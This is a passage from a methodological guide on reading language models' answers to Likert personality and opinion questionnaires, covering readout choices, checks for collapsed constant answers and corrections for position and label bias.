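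The template also affects how models describe themselves, which personality items require them to do. An item such as "I worry about things" can prompt either a disclaimer or a description of the model's own experiences. *As a Language Model* (2026) examined free-text replies from eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Without the template, the rate of disclaimers fell from 0.53 to 0.36, and the rate of replies that described the model's own experiences rose from 0.01 to 0.15.

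None of these experiments used a Likert questionnaire, but they suggest two effects that a template might have on answers to one. In the additive model, the template could strengthen the content term, as the résumé scores suggest, or the standing preference for certain answers, as the repetitive writing suggests. It could also strengthen both, and the result would then depend on the model and the items.

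### Reading an answer from probabilities or from text

The readout that needs the least compute compares the probabilities of the option labels as the first token of the reply. It takes one pass through the model and gives a full distribution. *"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) warns about this readout. As *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding, the most probable first token often does not match the answer in the written reply when tuned models answer survey questions. Khatun and Brown's counts of models that favoured A also differed between the two readouts.

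Cappelletti and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the first token of a reply may not show the model's answer. In "misalignment", the reply starts with something other than a label, such as "I believe the answer is A". In "misinterpretation", it starts with a word that matches a label but isn't meant as one, as in "A possible answer could be C". Digits are fairly safe from misinterpretation, but the Roman numeral I is also the first word of "I would say". Some of the effect of changing option symbols could therefore come from the readout.

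The researchers tested their prefill on eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly with factual questions. The table shows how often the most probable first token was a permitted label, without and with the prefill. MMLU and SciQ test knowledge, while Social IQa asks about everyday social situations.

| Model | MMLU | SciQ | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 2.4% → 100% | 69.6% → 99.9% |
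| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 95.7% → 99.9% | 90.9% → 99.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% → 61.9% | 3.5% → 73.1% | 56.5% → 53.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 11.7% → 86.7% | 35.7% → 93.3% |

The prefill nearly solved the problem for Llama-3.1-8B, but Phi-4-14B still started with something else on most MMLU questions, and Mistral-Nemo-12B got slightly worse on Social IQa.

Label probabilities can be useful even when the model's most probable first token is rarely a valid label. On SciQ, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a label for only 2.4% of questions, yet the most probable of the four labels was correct for 97.1%. By contrast, Gemma-2-9B's most probable label was correct for 31.8% of the same questions without the prefill and 98.3% with it. Opinion items have no right answers to check the labels against, so a survey researcher would struggle to tell a usable ranking of the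 labels from a misleading one.

Telling the model in the user's message to answer only with one of the options was less reliable than the prefill. On MMLU, this instruction raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%, close to the 72.1% reached with the prefill. But on an easy science test, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.2% to 78.7%, while the prefill raised it to 94.7%. The prefill could also lower accuracy, as it did for Gemma-7B on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, from 77.5% to 64.3%.

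Reading the written reply avoids the first-token problem, but the researcher must then handle replies with no clear answer. Schelb and colleagues had five models answer as invented people and collected 500 completed questionnaires from each. More specific format instructions reduced the number of unusable answers. Asking for JSON, a standard format for structured data, reduced it further, and no model refused to answer when asked for JSON.

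With restricted output, the software blocks every token that would lead to an answer outside the list. The researcher therefore never sees an invalid reply, which could have signaled a problem. For instance, if the software had allowed only digits at the start of Qwen3-0.6B's reply, it would have returned a digit every time, chosen from the meaningless distribution described above.

### Which readout matches people best?

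Ahnert and colleagues compared eight readouts on ten open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and collected 32 million answers. The models predicted real people's survey answers from short descriptions of those people. Three of the four surveys asked about vote choice, and the fourth had seven opinion questions with five-point Likert scales.

The table shows six of the readouts. In "restricted choice", the software forces the model to fill in a short JSON form with one permitted answer. "Restricted reasoning" adds a field for an explanation before the answer. In "stated distribution", the model writes a probability for each option. In "free reply, then classified", the model writes freely, and the same model then assigns the reply to an option. The figures are estimated differences in F1 from the plain first-token readout. F1 measures how well the predictions match people's answers, from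 0 to 1, and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

| Readout | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2025 | Likert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, only options allowed | +0.082 | +0.066 | −0.032 |
| First token after "My answer is" | +0.013 | +0.059 | −0.021 |
| Restricted choice | +0.148 | +0.218 | +0.015 |
| Restricted reasoning | +0.138 | +0.196 | +0.052 |
| Stated distribution | +0.118 | +0.216 | +0.011 |
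| Free reply, then classified | +0.127 | +0.184 | +0.037 |

Ahnert and colleagues advise against token probabilities and recommend trying restricted output first. The vote-choice results strongly support this advice. On the Likert questions, the differences were much smaller, and those for restricted choice and the stated distribution were not statistically significant. The prefill "My answer is" did slightly worse than no prefill, so the large gains on factual questions may not carry over to opinion scales.

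Restricted output did better partly because the comparison counted unusable answers as wrong, and the token-probability readouts produced more of them, especially with reasoning models. Restricted choice may also work like a long prefill, because the software writes the name of the answer field before the model chooses. This would make it safer than restricting the first token of a reply.

Reasoning before the answer did not consistently bring the models' answers closer to people's, although it reduced position bias in Li and colleagues' factual tests. The best readout for predicting people's votes may differ from the best one for measuring a model's own answers, since the prompts in this study gave the model the role of a political scientist.

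### Does the readout exaggerate prompt sensitivity?

If first-token probabilities can misrepresent a model's answers, they may also exaggerate some prompt effects. Hua, Tang and colleagues made this objection in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). As Schwager and colleagues summarise it, researchers rely too much on exact matches and log-probabilities, which makes models look more sensitive to prompts than they are.

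Schwager and colleagues used token probabilities in their Likert experiment, so the objection applies to their results. Most of their models put 10% to 15% of their probability on tokens outside the options, and the two larger Ministral models put over 30% there. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B put less than 2.2% there, but their answers still moved by about 0.6 steps between equivalent prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that the readout does not explain the shifts.

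A worst-case calculation supports the reply for these two models. Normalising could misplace off-option probability by up to four steps. If 2.2% of the probability is off the options under each of two prompts, the distance between the prompts could be wrong by at most 2 × 4 × 0.022, or about 0.18 steps. Qwen3-14B's average distance on the Big Five questionnaire was 0.58 steps, so at least 0.40 would remain. At 10% to 15% off-option probability, the possible error is 0.8 to 1.2 steps, which is larger than most of the distances in the experiment. The true error is probably much smaller, but the reply is conclusive only where nearly all the probability is on the options.

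It also leaves part of the objection unanswered. A distance between distributions counts every shift in probability, including shifts that leave the most probable answer unchanged. A researcher who records only that answer might therefore see the model's answers change less.

The survey comparison by Ahnert and colleagues tests the objection more directly, because they repeated each readout with four versions of the answer options: labelled or written out in full, in the original or reversed order. They measured agreement between the four sets of answers with Fleiss's kappa, which is

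(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A model that always chose the top line would score −0.33 on a single question, because reversing the list would change all its answers.

| Readout | Models of 1–3 billion | Models of 7–8 billion | Models of 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
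| First token, only options allowed | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free reply, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The objection is strong for models of 7 billion parameters or more. With the same models and questions, agreement roughly doubled or tripled when the researchers replaced the plain first-token readout with restricted choice or a free reply. For the smallest models, agreement was low with every readout. The first-token figure of 0.34 is the highest in that column, but it may exclude the worst runs, because the table leaves out those with more than 10% unusable answers.

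Better readouts can therefore make mid-sized and large models much steadier, but the smallest models seem to remain sensitive to the format whatever the readout. Schwager and colleagues leave open whether prompt effects would still outweigh persona effects with another readout. Researchers could test this by using the same design with repeated sampling instead of token probabilities.

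## How can a collapsed score be detected?

Long before survey researchers questioned language models, they faced a similar problem with people who fill in a questionnaire without reading it, which psychologists call careless responding. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (Welz and Alfons, 2023) uses a definition that depends only on whether the answers are based on the content of the items. This covers people who misunderstand an item as well as people who skip it, so it fits a language model better than a definition based on motivation would.

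Careless answers from survey respondents can be inconsistent, vary too little or arrive impossibly fast. The first two signs also apply to models, but speed does not, because the time a model takes to produce a digit doesn't show how it used the statement. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) applies three checks from survey research to models that label texts: shuffling the options, changing positions and asking an inverted version of the question.

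The procedure below combines such checks with others needed only for models. Each step can rule out a different explanation for a flat set of answers.

| Step | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Inspect the tokens and the valid mass | The readout produced the pattern |
| 2. Tabulate the raw answers | The answers vary and only the final score is flat |
| 3. Move the options and change the labels | Two of the three habits (label, position, meaning) |
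| 4. Pair statements with their negations | Sincere agreement, or disagreement, with every item |
| 5. Add statements with obvious answers | A genuine view that happens to be uniform or neutral |
| 6. Repeat with several instructions | An accident of one prompt, or variation that is only noise |

### Step 1: Inspect the tokens and the valid mass

The researcher first prints the exact tokens the model receives for one item and looks for template errors, such as a missing marker before the reply. The researcher then checks the valid mass, the share of probability on permitted answers, for every item. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) warns that a refusal such as "As an LLM I cannot..." can be far more probable than any option letter.

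A single space in the prompt can eliminate a model's valid answers. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 psychological questionnaires and counted how often the first token of the reply was a permitted answer. Adding one space after the prompt's final colon reduced Falcon-7B's share of valid answers from 100% to zero. Llama-2-13B also gave no valid answers with one space, but 97% of its answers were valid with two.

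Restricted output needs the same check because it always returns a permitted answer. Meyer and colleagues restricted the output of all their open models, including the five that collapsed. The constant answers alone cannot show whether those five models would have started their replies with a digit without the restriction.

When a script reads written replies instead, the researcher should count the unusable ones and read a sample of the rest. If the script keeps the first digit it finds, every reply that begins "On a scale from 1 to 5" will be scored 1. Weeber and colleagues extract every valid number in a reply, which makes such cases visible. In their survey of people, only 0.2% to 0.8% of ratings were invalid.

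If most of the probability lies outside the answer options, the model has not answered the questionnaire, and the researcher should fix the prompt before continuing. If the total probability on the options is high for every item, the repeated answer is one the model would actually give.

### Step 2: Tabulate the raw answers

Suppose a model answers 20 Likert items and the counts for options 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 18, 2 and 0. The modal share is 18/20 = 0.90. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the options:

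*E* = −[*p*(1) ln *p*(1) + … + *p*(5) ln *p*(5)] / ln 5,

where *p*(*k*) is the share of items with answer *k*, and an option that never occurs adds zero. It runs from 0 for a single repeated answer to 1 for an even spread. Here it is (0.095 + 0.230) / 1.609, or about 0.20. The mean answer is 3.1, and the variance across items is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The three measures can disagree, so it is worth computing all of them:

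| Counts for options 1 to 5 | Modal share | Normalised entropy | Variance across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 20, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 18, 2, 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 4.00 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Modal share and entropy don't depend on the order of the options, so they can be the same for a model that alternates between 3 and 4 as for one that alternates between the two ends of the scale. Variance distinguishes these two models, but it can be high even when a model uses only two options.

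Survey researchers have comparable figures for people. McCarty and Shrum's differentiation index is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18 in the example and can be at most 0.80 on a five-step scale. Celino and Re Calegari (2020), in *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface*, gave 100 people a 21-item questionnaire with five-step scales and found a mean index of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.09. An index of 0.18 would be about five standard deviations below that mean. The comparison is rough because the index also depends on what the items ask.

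The counts must come from raw answers, before reverse scoring. If a model answers 4 to all 20 items and half are reverse-keyed, reverse scoring subtracts those ten answers from 6 and turns them into 2s. The modal share then falls from 1.00 to 0.50, and the collapse appears to be gone.

Randomising the order of the options for each item can hide a position habit in the same way. Tosch and Berger (2014) do this deliberately in *SURVEYMAN*, a system for running online surveys. It shuffles unordered options and shows ordered scales forwards or backwards, so a person who always clicks the same spot produces answers that look random. The system then flags respondents whose answers are unusually unpredictable. In one survey it flagged about 15% of respondents, and a closer look showed that they had repeatedly clicked the same position. With a language model, the researcher can count the answers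 by label, by position and by meaning. A position habit gives a modal share of 1.00 in the count by position even when the count by meaning looks varied.

#### Why the longest run adds little

Straightlining means giving the same answer to item after item. Researchers usually measure it with the longstring index, which is the length of the longest run of identical answers. The index works for people because they go through a questionnaire in order and may tire partway. It is much less informative for a model that receives every item in a fresh context.

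In the example with 18 threes and two fours, the longest run is 18 if the fours come last and 6 if they fall on items 7 and 14. The modal share is 0.90 in both cases. The model gave the same answers each time and had no access to the order, so the difference in run length comes entirely from how the researcher arranged the items.

Run length becomes useful again when earlier answers stay in the context, as in a sequential interview or a battery. A model might answer five items sensibly and then copy its last answer for the rest. Welz and Alfons developed a method for finding the item at which a person stops paying attention. It looks for a lasting change in two series, one measuring repetition and the other how far the answers depart from those of attentive respondents. In simulations with a 300-item personality questionnaire, it detected almost all respondents who started straightlining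 partway through. It would probably miss a model that collapsed on the first item, because there would be no change to detect. A simpler check is to repeat the questionnaire with a fresh context for each item and see whether the long run disappears.

### Step 3: Move the options and change the labels

A constant 4 may come from the label 4, the fourth line or the meaning "agree". Two extra layouts are enough to tell these habits apart. One reverses the lines and lets each label move with its text, so the list runs from "5 = strongly agree" down to "1 = strongly disagree". The other keeps the texts in their usual order and reverses the labels, so the list runs from "5 = strongly disagree" down to "1 = strongly agree". The three habits predict these recorded labels:

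| Habit | Usual layout | Lines reversed | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the label 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always the fourth line | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Always "agree" | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Weeber and colleagues instead kept the numbers in place and reversed the verbal labels. This common layout cannot distinguish a habit of choosing a particular number from a habit of choosing a particular position, so it does not replace the two above.

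None of these reversals helps with a constant 3. The label 3, the third line and "neither agree nor disagree" stay together in every layout above, and all three habits predict 3 throughout. The researcher has to break the symmetry, for example by numbering the scale from 0 to 4 in one version and moving the neutral option, still labelled 3, to the bottom of the list in another:

| Habit | Usual layout | Numbered 0 to 4 | Neutral option last |
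|---|---|---|---|
| Always the label 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always the third line | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Always "neither" | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Real models may mix these habits, and new labels can change which answer a model prefers. A model might answer 4 with digit labels and B with letter labels, which fits no row of either table. The researcher should therefore compute the modal share separately for each layout. If it stays near 1.00 in all of them, the model has collapsed in each, even if the favoured answer changes. The researcher should also recheck the valid mass, because new labels can split into tokens differently.

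### Step 4: Pair statements with their negations

A model that answers 4 to "I worry about things" should not also answer 4 to "I do not worry about things". On a five-point scale, a consistent respondent's two answers add up to about 6. The sum is 8 for a model that always answers 4 and 4 for one that always answers 2, so the average sum over many pairs shows whether the model favors high or low numbers.

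Shu and colleagues reversed each of their questions in two ways, by inserting a word such as "not" and by rephrasing the statement without such a word. They then measured the share of original and reversed pairs on which the model's answer flipped. A model that always says "yes" would score 0%, while one that says "yes" or "no" at random, equally often, would score about 50%. A score far below 50% therefore suggests a fixed answer more than guessing. Most of their models had low scores.

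Using both kinds of reversal helps distinguish a fixed answer from trouble with negation. If a model contradicts itself only when the statement contains "not", it is probably misreading the word. A model that has collapsed onto "agree" should fail both versions equally. A few contradictory pairs are weak evidence of collapse, since people also tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect.

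Researchers who have tested many models can also look for fixed leanings across the whole group. Meyer and colleagues correlated each model's mean answer to forward-keyed items with its mean answer to reverse-keyed ones. In their model of responses, only the trait changes sign on reverse-keyed items, so the covariance between the two means is

variance of the bias − variance of the trait.

A positive correlation therefore shows that bias varies more between models than the trait does. Among 20,993 people, the correlations for the five personality traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the 56 models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81, and they stayed between +0.55 and +0.74 after the researchers removed the five constant models. Collapse was thus the extreme end of a bias that most of the models shared to some degree. However, because the correlation describes a group, it cannot identify which models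 have collapsed.

Negation pairs can't reveal a score that has collapsed to the midpoint. A model that answers 3 to everything gives pairs that add up to 6, as would a person with no view on either statement. The flip measure also has no natural value at the midpoint, because a neutral answer has no opposite.

### Step 5: Add statements with obvious answers

Survey researchers detect careless respondents with bogus items that any attentive respondent should reject, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", which Welz and Alfons mention. These items detect respondents who agree with everything, but a model that answers 1 or 2 to every item would pass. The set therefore also needs statements that any attentive respondent should accept.

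A researcher could mix ten obvious truths, such as "A week has seven days", with ten obvious falsehoods, such as "A week has nine days". These statements need the same instruction, scale and readout as the real items. The mean answer to the truths minus the mean answer to the falsehoods should be close to 4. A collapsed model gives a difference of 0 whatever its constant answer is, including 3.

Statements of fact are safer test items than statements about the respondent. "I have two hands" is obviously true for most people, but the right answer for a model depends on whether it is answering as itself or as an imagined person.

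*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) shows why such a check is needed. People and two large models read a short scenario and rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent a person in it was, from 1 to 7. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the lowest rating on all four items in 99.5% of its 210 responses. So did 28% of the people. A fixed preference for 1 would produce this result, but so would a harsh opinion of the person, because a low rating is unfavorable on every item. Adding the item "biased" or a few statements with obvious answers would have distinguished these explanations.

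Passing this step shows that the model can read a statement and choose the matching label. It does not show that the model's opinion answers depend on the statements, because an obvious fact favours one option much more strongly than an opinion item usually does. In the additive model, a preference of 2.0 for "3" would be outweighed by a fact that adds 5.0 to "5", but would still outweigh an opinion item that adds 1.2 to "4". A model that passes this step but answers 3 to every opinion item may have no lean on those items, or a lean too weak to overcome its preference for the midpoint. If the probability-weighted mean of the options changes from item to item, and the pattern persists when the layout changes, the statements are having some effect.

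### Step 6: Repeat with several instructions

The last step gives the whole questionnaire again under several instructions or layouts that mean the same thing. The researcher translates every answer back into its meaning on a common scale, then compares how much the answers vary between items with how much they vary between formats. Three invented models show the possible results for four items and three formats:

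| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 2, 4 |
| Format 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4, 2, 3, 3 |
| Format 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 2 |
| Share of variation between items | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Share between formats | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Remainder | 0% | 6% | 100% |

To get the item share, the researcher takes each item's mean over the formats, squares its distance from the overall mean, adds up the squares and multiplies the sum by the number of formats. The researcher then divides the result by the sum of the squared distances of all the individual answers from the overall mean. Swapping items and formats in this calculation gives the format share.

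Model A has collapsed in every format, and the answer it repeats changes with the format. Model B's answers depend on the statements. Model C would pass step 2 because its modal share is only 0.50 in each format, but its answer to an item in one format does not predict its answer to the same item in another. Llama-3.1-8B came close to this pattern on the logical questions of Hasan and colleagues. Random answers are also hard to detect in people. In the main simulations by Welz and Alfons, their method missed more than half of the respondents who started answering at random.

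Chance can produce a misleadingly high item share when there are few formats. Answers unrelated to the items can give an average item share of up to about 20% with five formats, and a third with three. The researcher can find the chance level by shuffling the answers among the items within each format and recomputing the share a thousand times. The real share should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones.

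Unlike the artifact share of Schwager and colleagues, this comparison includes the differences between items, which is why it can expose score collapse.

### Signs that mislead

A model that ignores the items can still give identical answers on every repeat, so consistency alone is not good evidence of a stable view. In the experiments by Shu and colleagues, the small model BLOOMZ-1B1 kept at least 95% of its answers under every change of punctuation, spacing and layout they tried, while the 7.1-billion-parameter model in the same family kept between 48% and 93%. The higher figures don't make the small model more trustworthy, because a program that always printed "Yes" would keep all of its answers. Consistency under rewording can mislead in the same way. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that most models were about as consistent as people across alternate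 forms of tests for sexism, racism and morality, but that the same models struggled badly when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options.

#### Undefined correlations and alpha

Reliability statistics can fail without any obvious warning when answers do not vary. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for people in a survey on retirement, gives the formula for Cronbach's alpha on a scale with *k* items:

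α = *k*/(*k* − 1) · (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Alpha is calculated from variances between respondents, or between repeated runs of one model. If every run gives the same answers, the variances are all zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The researchers who surveyed Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not compute alpha for this reason. Correlations between items are also undefined, since their formula divides by the spread of the answers.

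Software often records an undefined result as "not a number", and in most programming languages any less-than or greater-than comparison with that value is false. A script that flags a scale when a correlation is below 0.30 will therefore not flag a scale whose correlation is undefined, and the scale will be counted as passing. Researchers should count undefined results separately.

An undefined alpha does not prove score collapse either. A model that always answers 2 to the first item and 5 to the second also has zero variance between runs, although it distinguishes the items. The variance across items from step 2 shows whether the score has collapsed.

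Alpha can also be high when the answers barely differ between runs. In the same study of judgements about a person, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.876, close to the 0.915 for people. But its average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.33 points, compared with 1.41 for people. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* explains that alpha depends on how strongly the items correlate, so items that vary together within a very narrow range can still produce a high alpha. The paper therefore recommends checking the item variances alongside alpha.

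#### A neutral mean

A neutral mean can come from a balanced answer key or, as on the Political Compass Test, from averaging over several orders of the options. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) averages each questionnaire's scores over two versions of the scale, one running from high to low and the other from low to high. Publishing the two scores separately would distinguish a model that is neutral both times from one that always picks the last option and so scores 5 in one direction and 1 in the other.

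#### Little reaction to one part of the prompt

If a model's answers hardly change when a researcher rewords the persona or the item, the model may be failing to process that part of the prompt rather than being robust. Schwager and colleagues found almost no change in some small models, and they interpreted it as this kind of failure in Llama-3.2-1B. Their other results support this interpretation, since the model's answers also hardly changed when it was given an entirely different persona.

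The personality study provides independent support, because the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B is one of the five models that collapsed there. In the experiment by Schwager and colleagues, its answers still changed greatly between equivalent prompts, and by nearly the same amount for every item and persona. Together, the two studies suggest that this model behaves like Model A in step 6, whose answer depends on the option symbols and the instruction and hardly at all on the statement. This is an inference, because the studies used different prompts and questionnaires.

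To interpret a small shift in a model's answers after rewording, researchers can compare it with the shift after a change in meaning. If rewording an item moves the answers by 0.05 steps and replacing it with its opposite moves them by 2 steps, the model is robust to wording. If the opposite also moves them by 0.05 steps, its answers do not depend on the item's content.

### Choosing a cut-off

Researchers have not agreed on how uniform a set of answers must be to count as collapsed. Meyer and colleagues reported models with no variation at all, while Khatun and Brown grouped together models that answered "mostly or only" A. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) rejects a run on a seven-point questionnaire if all the answers are the same number. It also rejects a run if no answer falls below the midpoint of 4, or if none falls above it, because the questionnaire describes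 each trait both positively and negatively. The second rule catches a model that switches between 4 and 5, which a cut-off based on the share of the most common answer could miss. This rule suits long questionnaires better than short ones, where a moderate person might stay on one side by chance.

A modal share of 0.90 or more is weak evidence of collapse on a very short scale but strong evidence on a longer one. A respondent who reads every item and chooses the midpoint half the time, independently across items, has about a 3% chance of choosing it on all five items of a five-item scale. On a 20-item scale, the same respondent has about a one in 5,000 chance of choosing it 18 or more times.

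People's answers to the same questionnaire provide the most defensible reference point. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* checks whether a model's consistency falls outside the limits for human outliers. A researcher could also compute each human respondent's modal share and set the cut-off at the value that only 1% exceed. The human data should come from a layout similar to the model's, because layout may affect people's answers. When Celino and Re Calegari moved the same questions from a web form to a chat window, people's differentiation index fell from 0.65 to 0.62, possibly because the answer buttons stayed in one place on the screen. The researcher should also remove careless respondents before setting the cut-off, since they would raise it.

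Welz and Alfons recommend a false-alarm rate of no more than 1% for people, because researchers should have overwhelming evidence before they call someone careless. For a model, a false alarm requires only one more run, whereas a missed collapse can lead to a published claim about opinions that do not appear in the model's answers. A rate of 5% may therefore be reasonable if researchers check a flagged run further before deciding whether to exclude it.

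Without human data, a researcher can base the rule on the obvious statements from step 5. For example, they might call a run collapsed if the modal share on at least 20 raw answers is 0.90 or higher and the obvious truths score less than 1 point above the obvious falsehoods. Other cut-offs are defensible. Fixing them before seeing the answers matters more than their exact values, since choosing them afterwards could decide which models stay in the study.

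In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the researchers settled their measures, comparisons and statistical corrections before sending any requests to a model. They stored this plan with their code and identified the two analyses they added later. A plan for detecting collapse should also cover how to handle flagged runs. If researchers drop such runs without reporting them, readers cannot tell how often the model failed, so the published results should include the modal share of every run, even those left out of the analysis.

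## Can a collapsed score be repaired?

A researcher can repair some collapsed runs but not others, depending on what made the answers constant:

| Case | What the checks show | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty set-up | Low valid mass, a wrong template or a readout at the wrong place | Correct the fault and run the questionnaire again |
| Hidden content signal | The probabilities change with the statements, but a preference for a label or position decides the top answer | Adjust for the preference |
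| No content signal | The probabilities do not change consistently with the statements | Report the collapse, because the run contains no opinions to recover |

Adjusting a collapsed score makes sense only if the set-up is right. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that the probability on the four answer letters fell from 0.86 to 0.12 in one small model, whose most likely continuations had become the openings of prose sentences. Adjusted letter probabilities would therefore describe only about an eighth of that model's replies. The better remedy is to run the survey again, either with a prefill or by reading the answer from the written reply.

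A hidden signal and an absent one can look almost the same in a table of answers. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, damaged the model Qwen3-0.6B by rounding its weights to fewer bits. They gave each version 1,200 four-option questions, mostly from knowledge tests, and averaged the option probabilities over four orders:

| Bits per weight | Most frequent letter | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders averaged | Top probability, one order | Top probability, averaged |
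|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (undamaged) | D, 40% | 49.4% | 54.8% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 4 | A, 78% | 35.1% | 47.8% | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 3 | A, 87% | 25.4% | 26.0% | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The 4-bit and 3-bit versions both answered A most of the time. Averaging recovered much of the 4-bit version's lost accuracy, but the 3-bit version stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a high modal share whether an adjustment will work. The damage was artificial, and the questions had right answers, which opinion items lack.

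### Averaging over option orders

To average over orders, the researcher keeps the labels in place and moves the option texts. In each version of the item, the researcher records the probability of the label that currently carries each text. The adjusted probability of a text is the mean of these values:

*P*(text) = [*P*₁(label carrying the text) + … + *P*ₙ(label carrying the text)] / *n*.

Five answer options can be ordered in 120 ways, but five rotations are enough to put each option's text at every label once. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that rotation cancels a position preference exactly if the preference adds a fixed amount to the probability of each position.

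If the preference instead adds to the logits, as in the additive model described earlier, averaging the probabilities removes only part of it. In that model's example, item A alone would give "agree" a probability of 0.45, but the preference for "3" lowers this to 0.24. Averaging over five rotations raises it to 0.37, which makes "agree" the top answer but leaves the distribution too flat. Averaging the log probabilities and then normalising would recover 0.45 exactly.

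On real questions, Khan and colleagues found no clear difference in the 4-bit model's accuracy between averaging probabilities, averaging their logarithms and taking a majority vote. The number of orders mattered more. Accuracy rose from 44.5% with three orders to 47.8% with four, because only the full set of rotations puts every text at every label equally often.

The evidence closest to a Likert scale comes from models that score texts against a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared ten judgements in balanced orders with ten judgements in one fixed order. The judgements in balanced orders agreed better with human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons and were never detectably worse. The gains came from models with a strong position preference, such as Gemma-3-27B, which favoured the fifth position. These judges were larger than the models discussed here.

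Rotating a Likert scale also produces odd orders, such as "agree", "strongly agree", "strongly disagree", "disagree", "neither", which could change the answers. Many survey researchers therefore use only the usual order and its reverse, but this creates a different problem.

### Neutral scores from models that never answered "neutral"

A model that always picks the first line scores 1 when that line says "strongly disagree" and 5 when the scale is reversed. The average is 3, a neutral view that the model never expressed. The table shows how this habit compares with three others:

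| Habit | Usual order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first line | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Always the third line | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always "neither agree nor disagree" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always "agree" | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Reporting the score for each order separately exposes a model's tendency to choose the first line. For example, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the scale for half of the sampled answers and averages the two halves, but it also reports each half's mean, which reveals a large gap between them.

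Reversing the order of the five answers leaves "neither" on the third line, so it cannot distinguish a preference for that line from a preference for "neither". Rotating the answers can, because each one then appears on the third line once. Detecting a habit of choosing "agree" still requires reverse-keyed items.

Averaging across answer orders can also make a strong bias toward one letter look like uncertainty. In the 3-bit model above, the mean probability of the top answer was 0.77 within a single order but fell to 0.31 after averaging, close to the 0.25 of an even split.

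Comparing two separate averages shows whether they carry any information about the items. Khan and colleagues averaged over four rotations of the original answer order and over four rotations of its reverse, then counted how often the two averages had different top answers. They differed 19% of the time for the undamaged model, 31% at 4 bits and 71% at 3 bits. Two random guesses would differ 75% of the time.

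This check doesn't require known correct answers, so survey researchers could use it too. With five options, two random guesses would differ 80% of the time. The comparison should use the top answers or the whole distributions. If the model was only following a label, the mean on a five-step scale would be about 3 in both averages, so comparing means would miss the problem. A low rate of differing answers does not rule out that the model always answers "agree".

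### Dividing out the label preference

PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, estimates the label preference from a few items and removes it from the rest. It has four steps:

1. Choose a small share of the items, such as 5%, and run each one under all rotations of its option texts.
2. For each of these items, average the logarithm of each label's probability over the rotations. Convert the averages back to probabilities that add up to 1.
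3. Average the results over the chosen items to get one preference for each label.
4. Run the remaining items once, divide each label's probability by its preference and normalise.

The second step works because each label is paired with every option text once. The texts therefore add the same total to every label, so any remaining difference between the labels must come from the label preference. This assumes that neither the label preference nor the effect of each text depends on the order of the options.

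*SATA-BENCH* (2025) illustrates the division with four options. Suppose the estimated preferences for A to D are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and a new question has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each probability by the preference for that option gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which normalise to 0.33, 0.40, 0.13 and 0.13, so the top answer changes from A to B.

The table compares the methods for four 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, a knowledge test. Each cell gives the label bias, measured as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four correct letters, followed by the overall accuracy:

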